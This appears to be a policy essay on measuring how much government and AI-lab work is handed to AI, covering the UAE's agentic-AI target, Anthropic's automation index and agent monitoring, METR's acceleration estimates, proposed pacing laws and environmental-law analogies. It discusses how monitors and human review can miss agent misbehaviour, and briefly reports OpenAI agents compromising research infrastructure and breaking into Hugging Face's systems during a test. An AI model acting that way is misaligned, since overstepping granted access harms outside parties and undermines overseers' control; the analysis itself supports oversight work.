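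The UAE has published totals that it could measure its target against. Federal bodies completed more than 308 million digital transactions across 1,633 digital services in 2025, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government*. Half would be about 817 services or 154 million transactions. If a few services account for most transactions, the government could reach the transaction figure by handing only those services to AI agents.

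Both totals are imperfect measures of delegation. Ordinary software may already complete many of the 308 million transactions without an official. Replacing that software with an agent would raise AI's share but take no work from people. Both totals also leave out work that is not a digital service to the public, such as policy analysis and the procurement that one of the first four agents supports.

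It is also unclear what counts as moving a service to AI. If a procurement team that uses an AI assistant counts, the UAE could reach 50% with people still awarding every contract. If AI has to make the decisions, none of the first four agents clearly qualifies. The name is ambiguous too, because the Arabic term in Al Bayan means "assisting AI", while the English announcements use "agentic".

The minister's own team sets the indicators, so it could choose favourable ones. A ministry in a hurry could convert many small services or relabel existing automation as agentic. The cabinet could prevent this by setting one definition for every ministry. A sensible definition would require ministries to report at least two shares, of decisions and of staff time, and to separate work AI assists from work it completes alone.

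### Human review, appeals and taking services back

The cabinet's April and May statements on the programme contain no rule that a person must review an agent's decision, no right to appeal one, and no procedure for returning a service to staff. Al Bayan's and Gokulan's accounts of the November strategy don't mention any of these either. The UAE's administrative or data protection law may provide some of these protections.

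The programme does have some looser safeguards. The April plan made wider rollout depend on continuous assessment of performance and impact, so poor results could delay expansion, although the cabinet gave no threshold for this. In August officials adopted the principle "human leads, AI enables" for using agents in policy and strategy. Middle East AI News' *UAE launches strategic track for federal Agentic AI project* reports that they also outlined frameworks for classifying tasks. If these frameworks reserve some tasks for people, they could limit delegation more than the principle does.

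In October Al Olama described an "agent control tower" for following the decisions that AI makes, as Sky News Arabia's *الإمارات تكشف لأول مرة عن "برج مراقبة الوكلاء" لمتابعة قرارات الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) reported. AI systems and human reviewers will audit it continuously, according to Faisal (2026), in *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government*, an article on a small technology news site. The tower could catch an agent that starts making bad decisions, which would be valuable in a government that runs hundreds of them. But its operators, like the overseers that the EU's AI Act requires, would have no reason to object if accurate agents took over a whole ministry's work.

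The cabinet has also ordered a federal law on AI in health care that will cover legal liability and patients' rights. Such a law is a better model for the rest of the programme than a general principle, because a patient or a hospital could rely on it in a dispute.

Taking a service back may become harder as the programme advances. The headline of Sky News Arabia's *مجلس الوزراء برئاسة محمد بن راشد يعتمد "ميره" المساعد الشخصي الحكومي* (2026) calls Mira the unified and exclusive platform for government services, and Faisal reports that every service will be on it before the end of 2027. Mira handles requests, so officials could still decide the applications submitted through it. But if ministries close their own websites and counters, they would have to rebuild them to serve the public without Mira.

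Training 80,000 employees helps with supervision, since people who understand agents are more likely to notice when one goes wrong. It does less to make the handover reversible, because the courses teach staff to use AI tools, while taking a service back requires people who can do the work without them. Hosting agents on government infrastructure should make the state less dependent on outside suppliers, but it doesn't preserve the skills staff would need to take the work back, such as tax auditing.

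### AI in drafting and revising laws

The UAE began a separate plan to use AI in law-making a year before it set the 50% target. In April 2025 the cabinet approved what Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting* calls a "regulatory intelligence ecosystem". The system includes a map that links federal and local laws to court rulings, official procedures and public services. AI will track the effects of laws and recommend updates, and the government expects drafting to become up to 70% faster, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE to deploy agentic AI across 50% of government*. A new office within the cabinet oversees the plan.

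In 2026 the cabinet extended its use of AI to its own deliberations with the Cabinet AI Advisor, a set of 32 specialised AI advisers. They analyse the policies and legislation put before ministers, estimate the financial, economic, social and environmental effects, and recommend what to do. They use an approved set of sources and also track whether ministries carry out decisions. The cabinet also approved an AI-supported system for issuing its decisions quickly. In October a ministerial council was reviewing more projects in "legislative intelligence", according to Al Bayan's *منصور بن زايد يترأس المجلس الوزاري للذكاء الاصطناعي والتنمية* (2026).

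These systems could strengthen ministers' control. A minister who learns within weeks that a law is hurting small firms can correct it sooner than one who waits years for a review. Officials could also use the map to find contradictions between laws that they wouldn't have time to find themselves. The government describes the AI advisers as making recommendations for the cabinet to decide on.

However, AI could come to shape most of the process, including the choice put to ministers, while the cabinet still approves every law. One system might identify a problem and propose an amendment, another might draft it, and the AI advisers might then assess it and recommend approval. If the systems rely on the same data or miss the same problems, the later assessment would be a weak check on the first proposal. The number of laws ministers sign would not show how much AI had shaped them. It would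 be more useful to record who first proposed each change, how often ministers rejected or rewrote the AI's recommendation, and whether officials had produced an independent analysis.

The 50% target is also a poor measure of AI's role in law-making. Drafting an amendment might count as one task, or not at all if the government counts services, yet one amendment to the rules on benefits could change the outcome of 100,000 claims. A government could keep AI's share of tasks low and still hand over much of its political judgement if those few tasks set the rules for everything else.

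### The same figure as a minimum or a maximum

If the UAE's target applied to decisions, AI would have to make at least 50% of them. A government that feared becoming dependent on AI could use the same records to cap AI's share at 50%. For example, suppose AI decides 400,000 (40%) of a licensing department's 1,000,000 applications. The UAE's target would require the minister to move at least 100,000 more applications to AI, while the cap would allow the minister to move at most 100,000 more.

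Whether the rule sets a minimum or a maximum share also changes which errors to expect in the data. A ministry that must reach a minimum benefits from counting rarely used assistants as AI-run services, while one that must stay below a maximum benefits from describing AI's work as human work. Under either rule, a body other than the ministries should do the counting.

The UAE is unusually well placed to enforce a maximum. Its cabinet sets the target for the whole federal government, approves the timetable for connecting services and can order every ministry to stop, whereas no single authority in the EU or the United States is responsible for AI's share of a function across all the organisations that perform it. The cabinet currently uses this authority to speed up delegation, and the 75% pledges suggest it would welcome exceeding the target.

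This concentration of authority has a drawback, because a cabinet whose agents carry out its decisions needs fewer officials to cooperate. Davidson's worry about power passing to a few people therefore applies to the programme at least as much as the worry that everyone will lose control.

The government's survey of services, operations and tasks could supply the missing denominator. If officials recorded the number of decisions and staff hours for each item, then repeated the survey when the two-year period ends in April 2028, they could measure how much work had moved to AI and decide whether to continue.

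## Anthropic: checks on single actions and a measure of how much research AI leads

In September 2026 Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude AI models, estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development (R&D) in August, up from less than 1% in February. The UAE's programme lacks this kind of estimate of how much of a function AI performs. Anthropic also reported how often its monitoring software had stopped an AI agent from taking an action.

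AI R&D employs few people, but the systems it builds draft letters, assess claims and write software in many other functions. If AI also leads the research, people may lose influence over the systems that do the rest of society's work. The extreme case is full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops the next generation of AI by itself.

The figures come from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The post covers how much AI R&D is done by AI, how well the company oversees its agents' actions, and how it allocates computing power. Anthropic suggested that other developers could measure and publish the same things, according to *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), a post on a Korean forum for AI developers.

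### Checks on single actions

Anthropic monitors its agents in two stages. In the first, software checks an action before the agent carries it out, and can block or change it. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家, Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August and found that this software had blocked about one in 47,000. That is at least 21,000 blocks in the month, or nearly 700 a day.

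In the second stage, software searches transcripts of what agents have already done. It flags about 100,000 a week and passes the 50 or so with the highest priority to people, or about one in 2,000. At ten minutes each, reading all 100,000 would take more than 400 full-time reviewers, while reading 50 would take one person about a day. Because people read so few, their limited time hardly restricts Anthropic's use of agents, though it might restrict an insurer.

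This is a reasonable use of people's time, since someone who reads 50 well-chosen transcripts will probably find more than someone who skims thousands. But it means Anthropic has handed most of the oversight to software as well. If the number of flagged transcripts doubled and people still read 50 a week, their share of the checking would halve without any change in the block rate.

The block rate could not have shown the rise in AI-led research either. Suppose a laboratory completes 1,000 research tasks a month, each involving 10,000 agent actions. In February, AI plans and directs 10 of the tasks, while researchers plan and direct the other 990 and agents carry out their instructions. By August, AI plans and directs 260, but agents run the same kinds of command as before.

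| | February | August |
|---|---:|---:|
| Research tasks | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Tasks that AI leads | 10 | 260 |
| Agent actions | 10,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Actions that monitoring blocks | 213 | 213 |
| Block rate | 1 in 47,000 | 1 in 47,000 |
| AI-led share of tasks | 1% | 26% |

The benefits agency's review log grew nineteenfold as AI took over the drafting. At Anthropic, letting Claude lead more of the research doesn't add entries to the log, because a command to start an experiment looks the same whether a researcher or Claude decided the experiment was worth running. Anthropic's agents probably took many more actions in August than in February, but that could be because more experiments were run, with no change in who led them.

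### How the automation index works

To measure AI's share of the work, Anthropic first had to list the work, including what people do without AI. It sampled about 15,000 model R&D tasks from its internal records for July 2026, including workplace chat messages on Slack, and arranged them in a tree with 542 entries: the 378 most specific categories and 164 broader groups.

Claude next investigated how staff carry out the tasks and how much of the work AI does. A separate Claude model then rated the level of automation on a scale proposed by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works entirely by itself. In the levels between, AI assists, collaborates or leads. At AL4, AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise.

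The ratings become a percentage by a simple division:

AI-led share = total weight of the work that AI leads ÷ total weight of all the work

The index registers the shift because its denominator includes work that people lead, which a review log leaves out. Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously, but it collaborated or did more in over 90% of it. It led 26%, which leaves at least 64% at the "collaborates" level, so the AI-led share could rise a long way without AI entering any new area of research.

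### Four ways the 26% could mislead

The most obvious problem is that Claude rates Claude's work. Using a separate model for the final rating helps, but two versions of Claude may make the same mistakes. The records may also favour AI, because an agent leaves a detailed log of everything it does, while a researcher who solves a problem on a walk may leave one line in a chat message. A rater could easily give the agent too much credit as a result.

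Asking staff instead would not necessarily be better. In May 2026 METR (2026), a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report that relied partly on a staff survey. METR thought the survey gave little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because such questions are hard to answer accurately. Outsiders could provide a better check by rating a random sample of the tasks and comparing their ratings with Claude's. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, so they should be able to do this.

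The cut-off between levels can also exaggerate a change. Suppose AI counts as leading a task once it does 75% of the work, and its contribution rises from 70% to 80% in 26 of 100 equally weighted task categories. The AI-led share jumps from 0% to 26%, although AI's average contribution across all 100 has risen by only 2.6 percentage points. Publishing the share of work at every level, for every month, would let readers tell a jump like this from a larger change in AI's contribution.

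The choice of weights matters just as much. Working hours are a natural choice, but AI changes them. Suppose coding and planning each took staff 100 hours a month, and Claude then takes over the coding, leaving staff five hours of supervision. Claude leads 50% of the work if tasks are weighted by the original hours, but about 5% (5 of 105 hours) if they are weighted by the hours staff work now. Price indices have a similar problem because people buy different things when prices change, and economists often publish more than one version.

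AI also changes what work a company does. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, called the fraction of work done by AI a relatively useless measure for this reason. If people lead 740 tasks and AI leads 260, AI's share is 26%. If experiments then become so cheap that AI runs 1,000 more small ones, its share rises to 63%, although people lead as many tasks as before. This is a good reason to publish the number of human-led tasks beside the share, but the share is still useful, because people who lead 740 of 2,000 tasks direct less of the company's research than people who lead 740 of 1,000.

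Changes in the mix of work also affect the comparison with February. The categories come from July's records, so they would omit any kind of work that staff had stopped doing by then. The increase from under 1% to 26% in six months is large, and none of these problems seems likely to have made a fall look like a rise. Its exact size is much less certain than its direction.

### METR's estimate of how much faster research is going

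METR instead estimated how fast Anthropic's models were improving. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on the estimate for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 times or 3 times would not have surprised them.

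The main public evidence is an index of benchmark scores. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

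METR's estimate and Anthropic's index measure different things, but together they suggest that the 26% understates AI's effect on research. If AI accounts for 80% of an increase from 1 to 2, AI would by itself have raised the pace to about 1.8. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, gives the overall speed-up when only part of a process becomes faster:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

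Here p is the fraction of the work that becomes faster and s is how many times faster it becomes. If AI sped up only the 26% of work that it leads, the overall speed-up could not exceed 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35, even if that work became infinitely fast. Doubling the speed of the 90% of work where AI at least collaborates would give an overall speed-up of 1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.45), or about 1.8. The calculation is rough because it treats research as a series of steps and benchmark scores as a measure of progress through them. Even so, most of the acceleration probably comes from work that people still lead.

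Outsiders can't fully check METR's conclusion. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could help other AI developers go faster, which is a legitimate concern when people already worry that AI development is too fast. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for giving METR so much access but thought Congress should see the full report, and in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) he backed a proposal to subpoena the company for it.

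### OpenAI's figures and a fuller set of measures

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has also published several measures. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that by mid-August the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, agents had run for less time in total than people worked. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) described this as three days of research output for every human day. But OpenAI measured how long agents ran rather than their output, so an agent that spends eight hours on a failed approach still adds a full workday to the total.

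OpenAI also sorted its agents' output using Epoch AI's list of research activities, which runs from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. Very little of that output was high-level planning. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. According to the company, people still set research priorities, judge ideas and decide whether to scale up or stop a system, which suggests that researchers have so far kept the most consequential part of the job.

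According to OpenAI, agents' success rates on the tasks researchers gave them generally rose between January and July, at several levels of difficulty. An AI classifier judged the results, and the company counted only tasks whose outcome it could determine.

These rates cover only tasks that researchers chose to give to agents, so they don't measure AI's share of all the tasks. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 tasks a month and its agents' success rate rises from 25% in January to 50% in July. If researchers gave agents 200 tasks in each of those months, the share of all tasks that agents completed would rise from 5% to 10%. If they gave agents 200 in January and 600 in July, it would rise from 5% to 30%.

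| Measure | Figure | Does it count work that people do without AI? |
|---|---:|---|
| Anthropic's block rate | 1 in 47,000 actions | No |
| Anthropic's automation index | Claude leads 26% | Yes |
| METR's estimate of pace | About 2 times as fast | Only through its effect on the models |
| OpenAI's agent effort | 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday | Yes, as human workdays |
| OpenAI's success rates on researchers' tasks | Generally rose from January to July | No |

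Tests of what models can do cannot replace any of these. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated public models for METR on tasks relevant to AI research. Such tests help predict what companies could hand over next, but a company may leave a capable model unused or give important work to a poor one.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose a broader set of 14 metrics in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*. They are most interested in the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight the research process needs and how much it gets. Automation can change both. Agents increase the need by producing more code and experiments for people to check. If researchers also stop working directly with the systems, they may lose the detailed knowledge they need to find errors. But AI could free researchers' time for checking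 or help them check, and more capable models could make fewer mistakes.

Several of their metrics would fill gaps in Anthropic's figures. One is how researchers divide their time, which could show whether they still do enough research to stay good at it. Another is how companies use AI in high-stakes decisions. The share of work that AI leads doesn't show this, since AI could lead 26% of a company's work, all of it routine, or only 5%, including decisions about what to train next. Chan and colleagues also want companies to review past work to find how often errors got past their reviewers. A block rate can't show that, because it is low both when agents behave well and when the monitor misses most of what they do wrong.

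Chan and colleagues stress that the metrics are most useful together. A company that uses AI for more high-stakes decisions while finding more defects in AI's work has more reason to worry than either trend alone would give it. Chan and colleagues also recommend that governments set up confidential reporting, possibly with totals for the whole industry. This would partly solve the problem behind Anthropic's redactions, because a regulator could see commercially sensitive figures and publish only the total.

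### What happens to review when output doubles

AI has taken over coding more visibly than any other work, and human review is under the most pressure there. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers were each contributing eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026, but says this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity. Engineers now direct and review code more than they type it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review has become the bottleneck, which Anthropic calls a textbook case of Amdahl's law.

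Suppose a software firm orders its developers to double their output with AI. They propose twice as many code changes, and the firm later reverses the same share of them as before. Like the benefits agency's steady overturn rate, that share would not show whether reviewers were still checking carefully.

A reversal also depends on someone noticing the fault. Reviewers who understand less of the code each year may notice fewer faults, which would make the rate look better even though oversight had weakened.

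When review becomes a bottleneck, it slows the handover of work to AI, at least for a while, and gives the company a strong reason to automate the reviewing. Anthropic has already automated the review of its agents' transcripts, and people read one flagged case in 2,000.

### The threshold for automated research

IT之家's account of the automation index gives no level at which Anthropic would slow its research or return work to people. The company's early warning threshold for automated R&D concerns acceleration, not the share of work that AI leads, and even that threshold has proved hard to apply.

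In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it at less than double. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators.

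METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but judged it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further after reading the later assessment, writing that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold appeared to have been crossed.

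The difference between 1.97 and the threshold of 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty. METR's interval for the benchmark trend runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so the data aren't precise enough to show which side of the threshold the company is on. At present, the company makes the estimate itself, even though it would face the consequences of crossing the threshold. A stricter rule would treat the threshold as crossed once an outside evaluator found it plausible that it had been. On METR's reading, that would have happened by July.

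Anthropic seems to accept that publishing figures is not enough. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* says automated R&D could amplify other risks, including loss of control, and argues that transparency alone is "no longer sufficient" and that governments must do more.

### Restricting one model at OpenAI

OpenAI's experience provides rare evidence of what a restriction does. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and learns from its results. A company can therefore stop a large part of its AI research when it has a strong enough reason.

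On 7 August OpenAI further restricted one model, Astra, because of early evidence that it might have critical hacking capabilities. In the analysed training work, computing power used for Astra-class models fell by 59.2% over the following week, while computing power used for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the decline. These figures imply that the other models had been using about three times as much computing power as Astra-class models, and that the total fell by about 2%.

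OpenAI concluded that computing power will naturally shift to other uses when new controls are introduced. The restriction may still have served its purpose of containing a model with dangerous skills, but it did very little to limit how much research the company carried out. A rule meant to slow research as a whole would have to cover the work that moves elsewhere.

### Amodei's proposed wait, and objections to it

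In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow the growth of AI capabilities. He argued that recursive self-improvement had begun across the industry, and cited an incident in which OpenAI's agents, during a test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By then 1,386 employees of leading AI companies had signed a statement asking the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI development.

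In November, in the second part of his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed legislation that would include a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. He also wanted outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training, but he opposed a general pause.

The effect of a wait depends on how much faster the new model would make the research. Suppose the next generation needs W days of work at the old pace, the new model would make that work s times faster, and the law imposes a wait of w days, during which the old model carries on. As long as the wait is shorter than W, the delay is:

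delay = w × (1 − 1/s)

If the next generation needs 180 days at the old pace and the new model doubles the speed, it would take 90 days without a wait and 135 days with a 90-day wait. If the new model makes research ten times faster, it would take 18 days without a wait and 99 with one. The wait therefore slows development a little at today's pace and a lot if each model builds its successor in a few weeks, which is the situation people fear most. This is the best argument for the wait. Evaluators would have at least 60 days to examine a model before it started shaping the next, however fast research had become.

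The rule needs a definition of "much stronger", and companies would have an incentive to keep their models just below that threshold. Two models that each fall slightly short of it could together bring as much progress as one that crosses it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested basing common limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before it goes through reinforcement learning. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) welcomed shared measures of this kind and published Anthropic's loss figures, but warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. A wait based on loss alone would leave out improvements from reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve science problems, among other things.

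It is also unclear what counts as a model "helping". Lorica asks what regulators should count as AI-driven self-improvement, which is hard to answer when AI at least collaborates in over 90% of the work. The automation levels could supply a definition. For example, a law might let a new model assist researchers during the wait but not lead any of their work.

Pachocki thinks the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is the need to build defences against attackers, who will also have capable AI. But he also thinks that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Kahn finds the defence argument circular, because its proposed answer to the danger of powerful AI is more powerful AI. One possible solution is to exempt defensive work from the wait, but a model that finds software flaws for defenders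 can also find them for attackers.

Under Pachocki's common limits, companies would not pass a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached an agreed milestone. A fixed wait like Amodei's is easier to enforce because it is clear when 90 days have passed, but it expires even if the evaluators have found nothing reassuring. Requiring a milestone can keep the restriction in place for as long as the problem lasts, though companies and regulators will argue about whether the milestone has been reached. Combining the two would probably work better than either, with a minimum wait that ends only once the model has passed a test.

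David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the rules to protect themselves from competitors. That is a fair worry about expensive testing requirements, which large companies can afford more easily than small ones. It applies less to the wait, which would most hold back the companies with the strongest models and give their rivals time to catch up. For the same reason, a US law would reduce American companies' lead over foreign ones unless other countries adopted similar rules.

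Even a well-enforced wait would limit how quickly research speeds up, but not how much of it AI leads. During the 90 days, the existing model could continue to lead 26% of the work, and the company could use the time to hand it more. Chan and colleagues mention the more direct option of requiring a minimum level of human involvement in AI R&D. A legislature could set that minimum using an index like Anthropic's, as long as someone other than Claude and Anthropic did the rating. The legislature would also have to decide whether the people who lead the remaining work can really change its direction, which RAND's model is better suited to measure.

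## Environmental and financial regulation: rules for effects that add up

Environmental and financial regulators have spent decades trying to measure and limit combined effects, because many acts that are acceptable individually can together ruin a river or bring down a banking system. Anthropic's automation index measures how much of the company's research AI leads but sets no limit, and New York's transfer ban can stop work from moving to AI, although nobody adds up how much has moved.

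### Kahn's railway

The economist Alfred Kahn named the problem in *The tyranny of small decisions* (1966). His example was the passenger railway at Ithaca, New York, which was the only reliable way in and out of town in bad weather. In good weather people drove, flew or took the bus, and the railway lost so much money that it stopped carrying passengers. Travellers had chosen sensibly for each trip, but nobody had asked the residents whether they wanted to lose the railway.

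Suppose 100 consumers each choose option x, and the market combines their choices into a large outcome, X. In a passage quoted in Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016), Kahn argued that the same people would not necessarily have voted for X if offered it as a single decision. He blamed the "narrowness of the contexts" in which consumers choose. Sometimes people would have voted for the result, and he didn't claim that small decisions always add up badly.

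Suppose 10,000 residents would each pay $20 a year, on top of any fares, to know that a train will run when it snows. The service is then worth $200,000 a year to them as a standby. If the line loses $150,000 a year, it is worth keeping open. But the company can only sell tickets, so it can't charge people for having the train available when they rarely ride it, and the line closes.

Like the train in winter, caseworkers who can decide a claim unaided are most valuable when the AI fails or when people want to change course. A manager who compares the cost of an AI draft with the cost of a caseworker's hour leaves out this standby value with every new batch of claims.

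### The US cumulative-impact test

*NEPA Without CEQ* (Behimer and Courchesne, 2026) calls the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) a cornerstone of US federal environmental law. The act, which took effect in 1970, requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. For most of the period from 1978 to 2025, regulations from the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), a White House body, also required agencies to consider cumulative impact. Agencies had to add a project's own impact to that of past, present and reasonably foreseeable actions, "regardless of what agency (Federal or non-Federal) or person" took them (quoted in Paterson, 2026, *After Cumulative Effects*).

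The same test would change the paperwork in the benefits agency, where AI's share of drafting rose from 5% to 95%. Suppose the agency raised that share in ten expansions of nine percentage points each, and a manager had to approve a file for every expansion.

| Expansion | Ordinary file | File with a cumulative test | Under a 50% cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 9 points more | From 5% to 14% | Allowed |
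| 5th | 9 points more | From 41% to 50% | Allowed |
| 6th | 9 points more | From 50% to 59% | Refused |
| 10th | 9 points more | From 86% to 95% | Refused |

The test would let anyone who opened the tenth file see that staff would soon be drafting almost no claims. Without it, the ten files would look alike, and a manager who approved the first would have little reason to refuse the tenth. Reviewers who consider one case at a time can therefore take the combined effect into account, as long as the law requires every file to report it.

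Dobkin (2025) explains in *NEPA Narrowed* that the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires agencies to take a "hard look" at a project's likely effects but sets no substantive environmental limits. The Supreme Court wrote in 1989 that NEPA "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". An agency could find that one more project would push a river past what its fish can survive, publish the finding, and still approve the project.

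In practice, NEPA held projects back because opponents could sue over an incomplete review. Dobkin notes that litigation made reviews longer and more expensive, and that people began to ask whether a disclosure law had become a tool for blocking projects. Lawsuits are a poor way to set limits because the delay depends on who can afford a lawyer and how well the agency wrote its review, so they can hold up a wind farm as easily as an oil pipeline.

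### How well the test worked

Keystone XL, a proposed pipeline from Alberta's tar sands to the United States, shows the test both working and failing. The State Department had to review it because it would cross the border. According to Paterson, the department's 2014 review considered the pipeline's capacity together with that of another, the Alberta Clipper, and estimated that tar-sands crude causes about 17% more greenhouse-gas emissions per barrel than average US crude, from extraction to use. But in 2018 a federal judge, Brian Morris, found that the department had failed to analyse cumulative emissions properly, set aside its 2017 approval and ordered more work.

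The reviews informed the decision but did not settle it. President Obama refused the permit in 2015, President Trump granted it in 2017, and President Biden revoked it in 2021. Each had much the same climate evidence available.

Courts sometimes forced agencies to count effects they had left out. In a 2017 case about the Sabal Trail gas pipeline, the federal appeals court in Washington told the energy regulator to estimate the emissions from burning the gas that the new pipelines would carry. But such cases can't show how often the test worked, because courts see only the reviews that someone challenges. In thousands of smaller reviews, agencies may have added up the effects carefully or dismissed them in a paragraph. The Keystone review is not encouraging, since the State Department left out part of the total even though the review was one of the most closely watched in the country.

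### What remains of it

The test has lost most of its legal force since 2025. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the 1977 executive order that CEQ relied on for its power to make binding rules, and CEQ then withdrew all its NEPA regulations, effective 11 April. In a memorandum, CEQ told agencies to analyse "reasonably foreseeable effects" and noted that the Act does not use the term "cumulative effects". A 2020 rule had also deleted the definition of cumulative effects, but the Biden administration restored it, so a later government could bring it back.

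On 29 May 2025 the Supreme Court narrowed the Act itself in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. The case concerned a railway that would connect Utah's oil fields to refineries on the Gulf Coast. A lower court had faulted the federal railway regulator for not fully examining the extra drilling and refining that the line would encourage. The justices rejected that reasoning by 8 votes to 0. *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County* (Kranz and Perls, 2025) summarises the ruling as saying that an agency need not analyse the effects of projects that are separate in time or place from the one before it, or that it doesn't control. The Court summed up how judges should treat agencies' reviews in "one word: Deference", as quoted in *New NEPA Limits on the Horizon* by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond.

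Agencies can still choose to study these wider effects. But the appeals court in Washington has since held that the ruling overturned the court's Sabal Trail decision, and the energy regulator no longer considers such analysis mandatory.

Paterson thinks the ruling severely weakens cumulative review in general, although the Court never says so. That may be a slight overstatement, because the Court was concerned with the effects of other projects. If a factory discharges waste into a lake that is already close to its limit, the resulting damage is arguably still an effect of the factory, and the state of the lake is relevant. But no government-wide regulation now requires agencies to add up everyone else's discharges.

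The majority's reasoning has some appeal, because a railway regulator knows little about oil refining and can't control it, so making it write hundreds of pages on the subject may achieve nothing. The same objection would apply if each benefits agency had to investigate how much AI every other agency used. Yet an agency that counted only its own claims would miss what was happening across the whole function. The practical answer is for one body to collect the figures and publish the total, so that each agency only has to copy it into the file and add its own expansion of AI use.

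### A cap on the total

Congress took a different approach to acid rain, which forms when sulphur dioxide from coal-burning power stations reacts in the air. Earlier federal rules had limited how much sulphur dioxide a new station could emit for each unit of heat it produced. Such a limit has the same weakness as the agency's overturn rate, because a station that burns twice as much coal emits twice as much sulphur dioxide at the same rate per unit of heat.

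The Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990 instead capped power stations' total sulfur dioxide emissions at 8.95 million tons a year from 2010, about half of the 17.3 million tons the stations emitted in 1980. The government issues allowances, each covering one ton. Every station measures its emissions with monitors in its chimneys and must surrender an allowance for each ton, but it can buy spare allowances from other stations. A station without enough allowances pays a fine, which the law set at $2,000 a ton, adjusted for inflation, and gives up the missing allowances from a later year.

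By 2010 the stations were emitting about 5.1 million tons, well below the cap. Cheap low-sulphur coal and stricter later rules explain part of the fall. But the cap, unlike NEPA, limited total emissions. Once the allowances had run out, a new power station could not add to the total, however clean or useful it was.

The right-hand column of the table applies this idea to the benefits agency. The sixth expansion fails because of the five before it, even if nobody finds a fault in the AI. A government could let agencies trade their allowances, so that AI was used where it saved the most work.

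A national cap with tradable allowances doesn't control where the pollution ends up, so several stations near one lake could buy allowances and keep damaging it. In the earlier example of three agencies that share a function, AI drafted 23% of all decisions. A 50% cap on the whole function would have let that share more than double, even though one of the agencies had almost stopped deciding claims by hand. A workable rule would need a ceiling for each agency as well as one for the total.

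### Smuha's proposal to borrow from environmental law

In *Beyond the individual* (2021), Smuha, a legal scholar at KU Leuven in Belgium, argues that the EU should treat some effects of AI as it treats pollution. Smuha distinguishes harm to a person, harm to a group of people, and harm to an interest that everyone shares, such as the rule of law. One example is similar to the benefits agency. Officials may lack the knowledge to judge an AI system's recommendation, and a backlog can make careful review seem like mere delay. A claimant can appeal a wrong decision, but people who never claim benefits also lose something if officials can no longer answer for the legality of what their office does.

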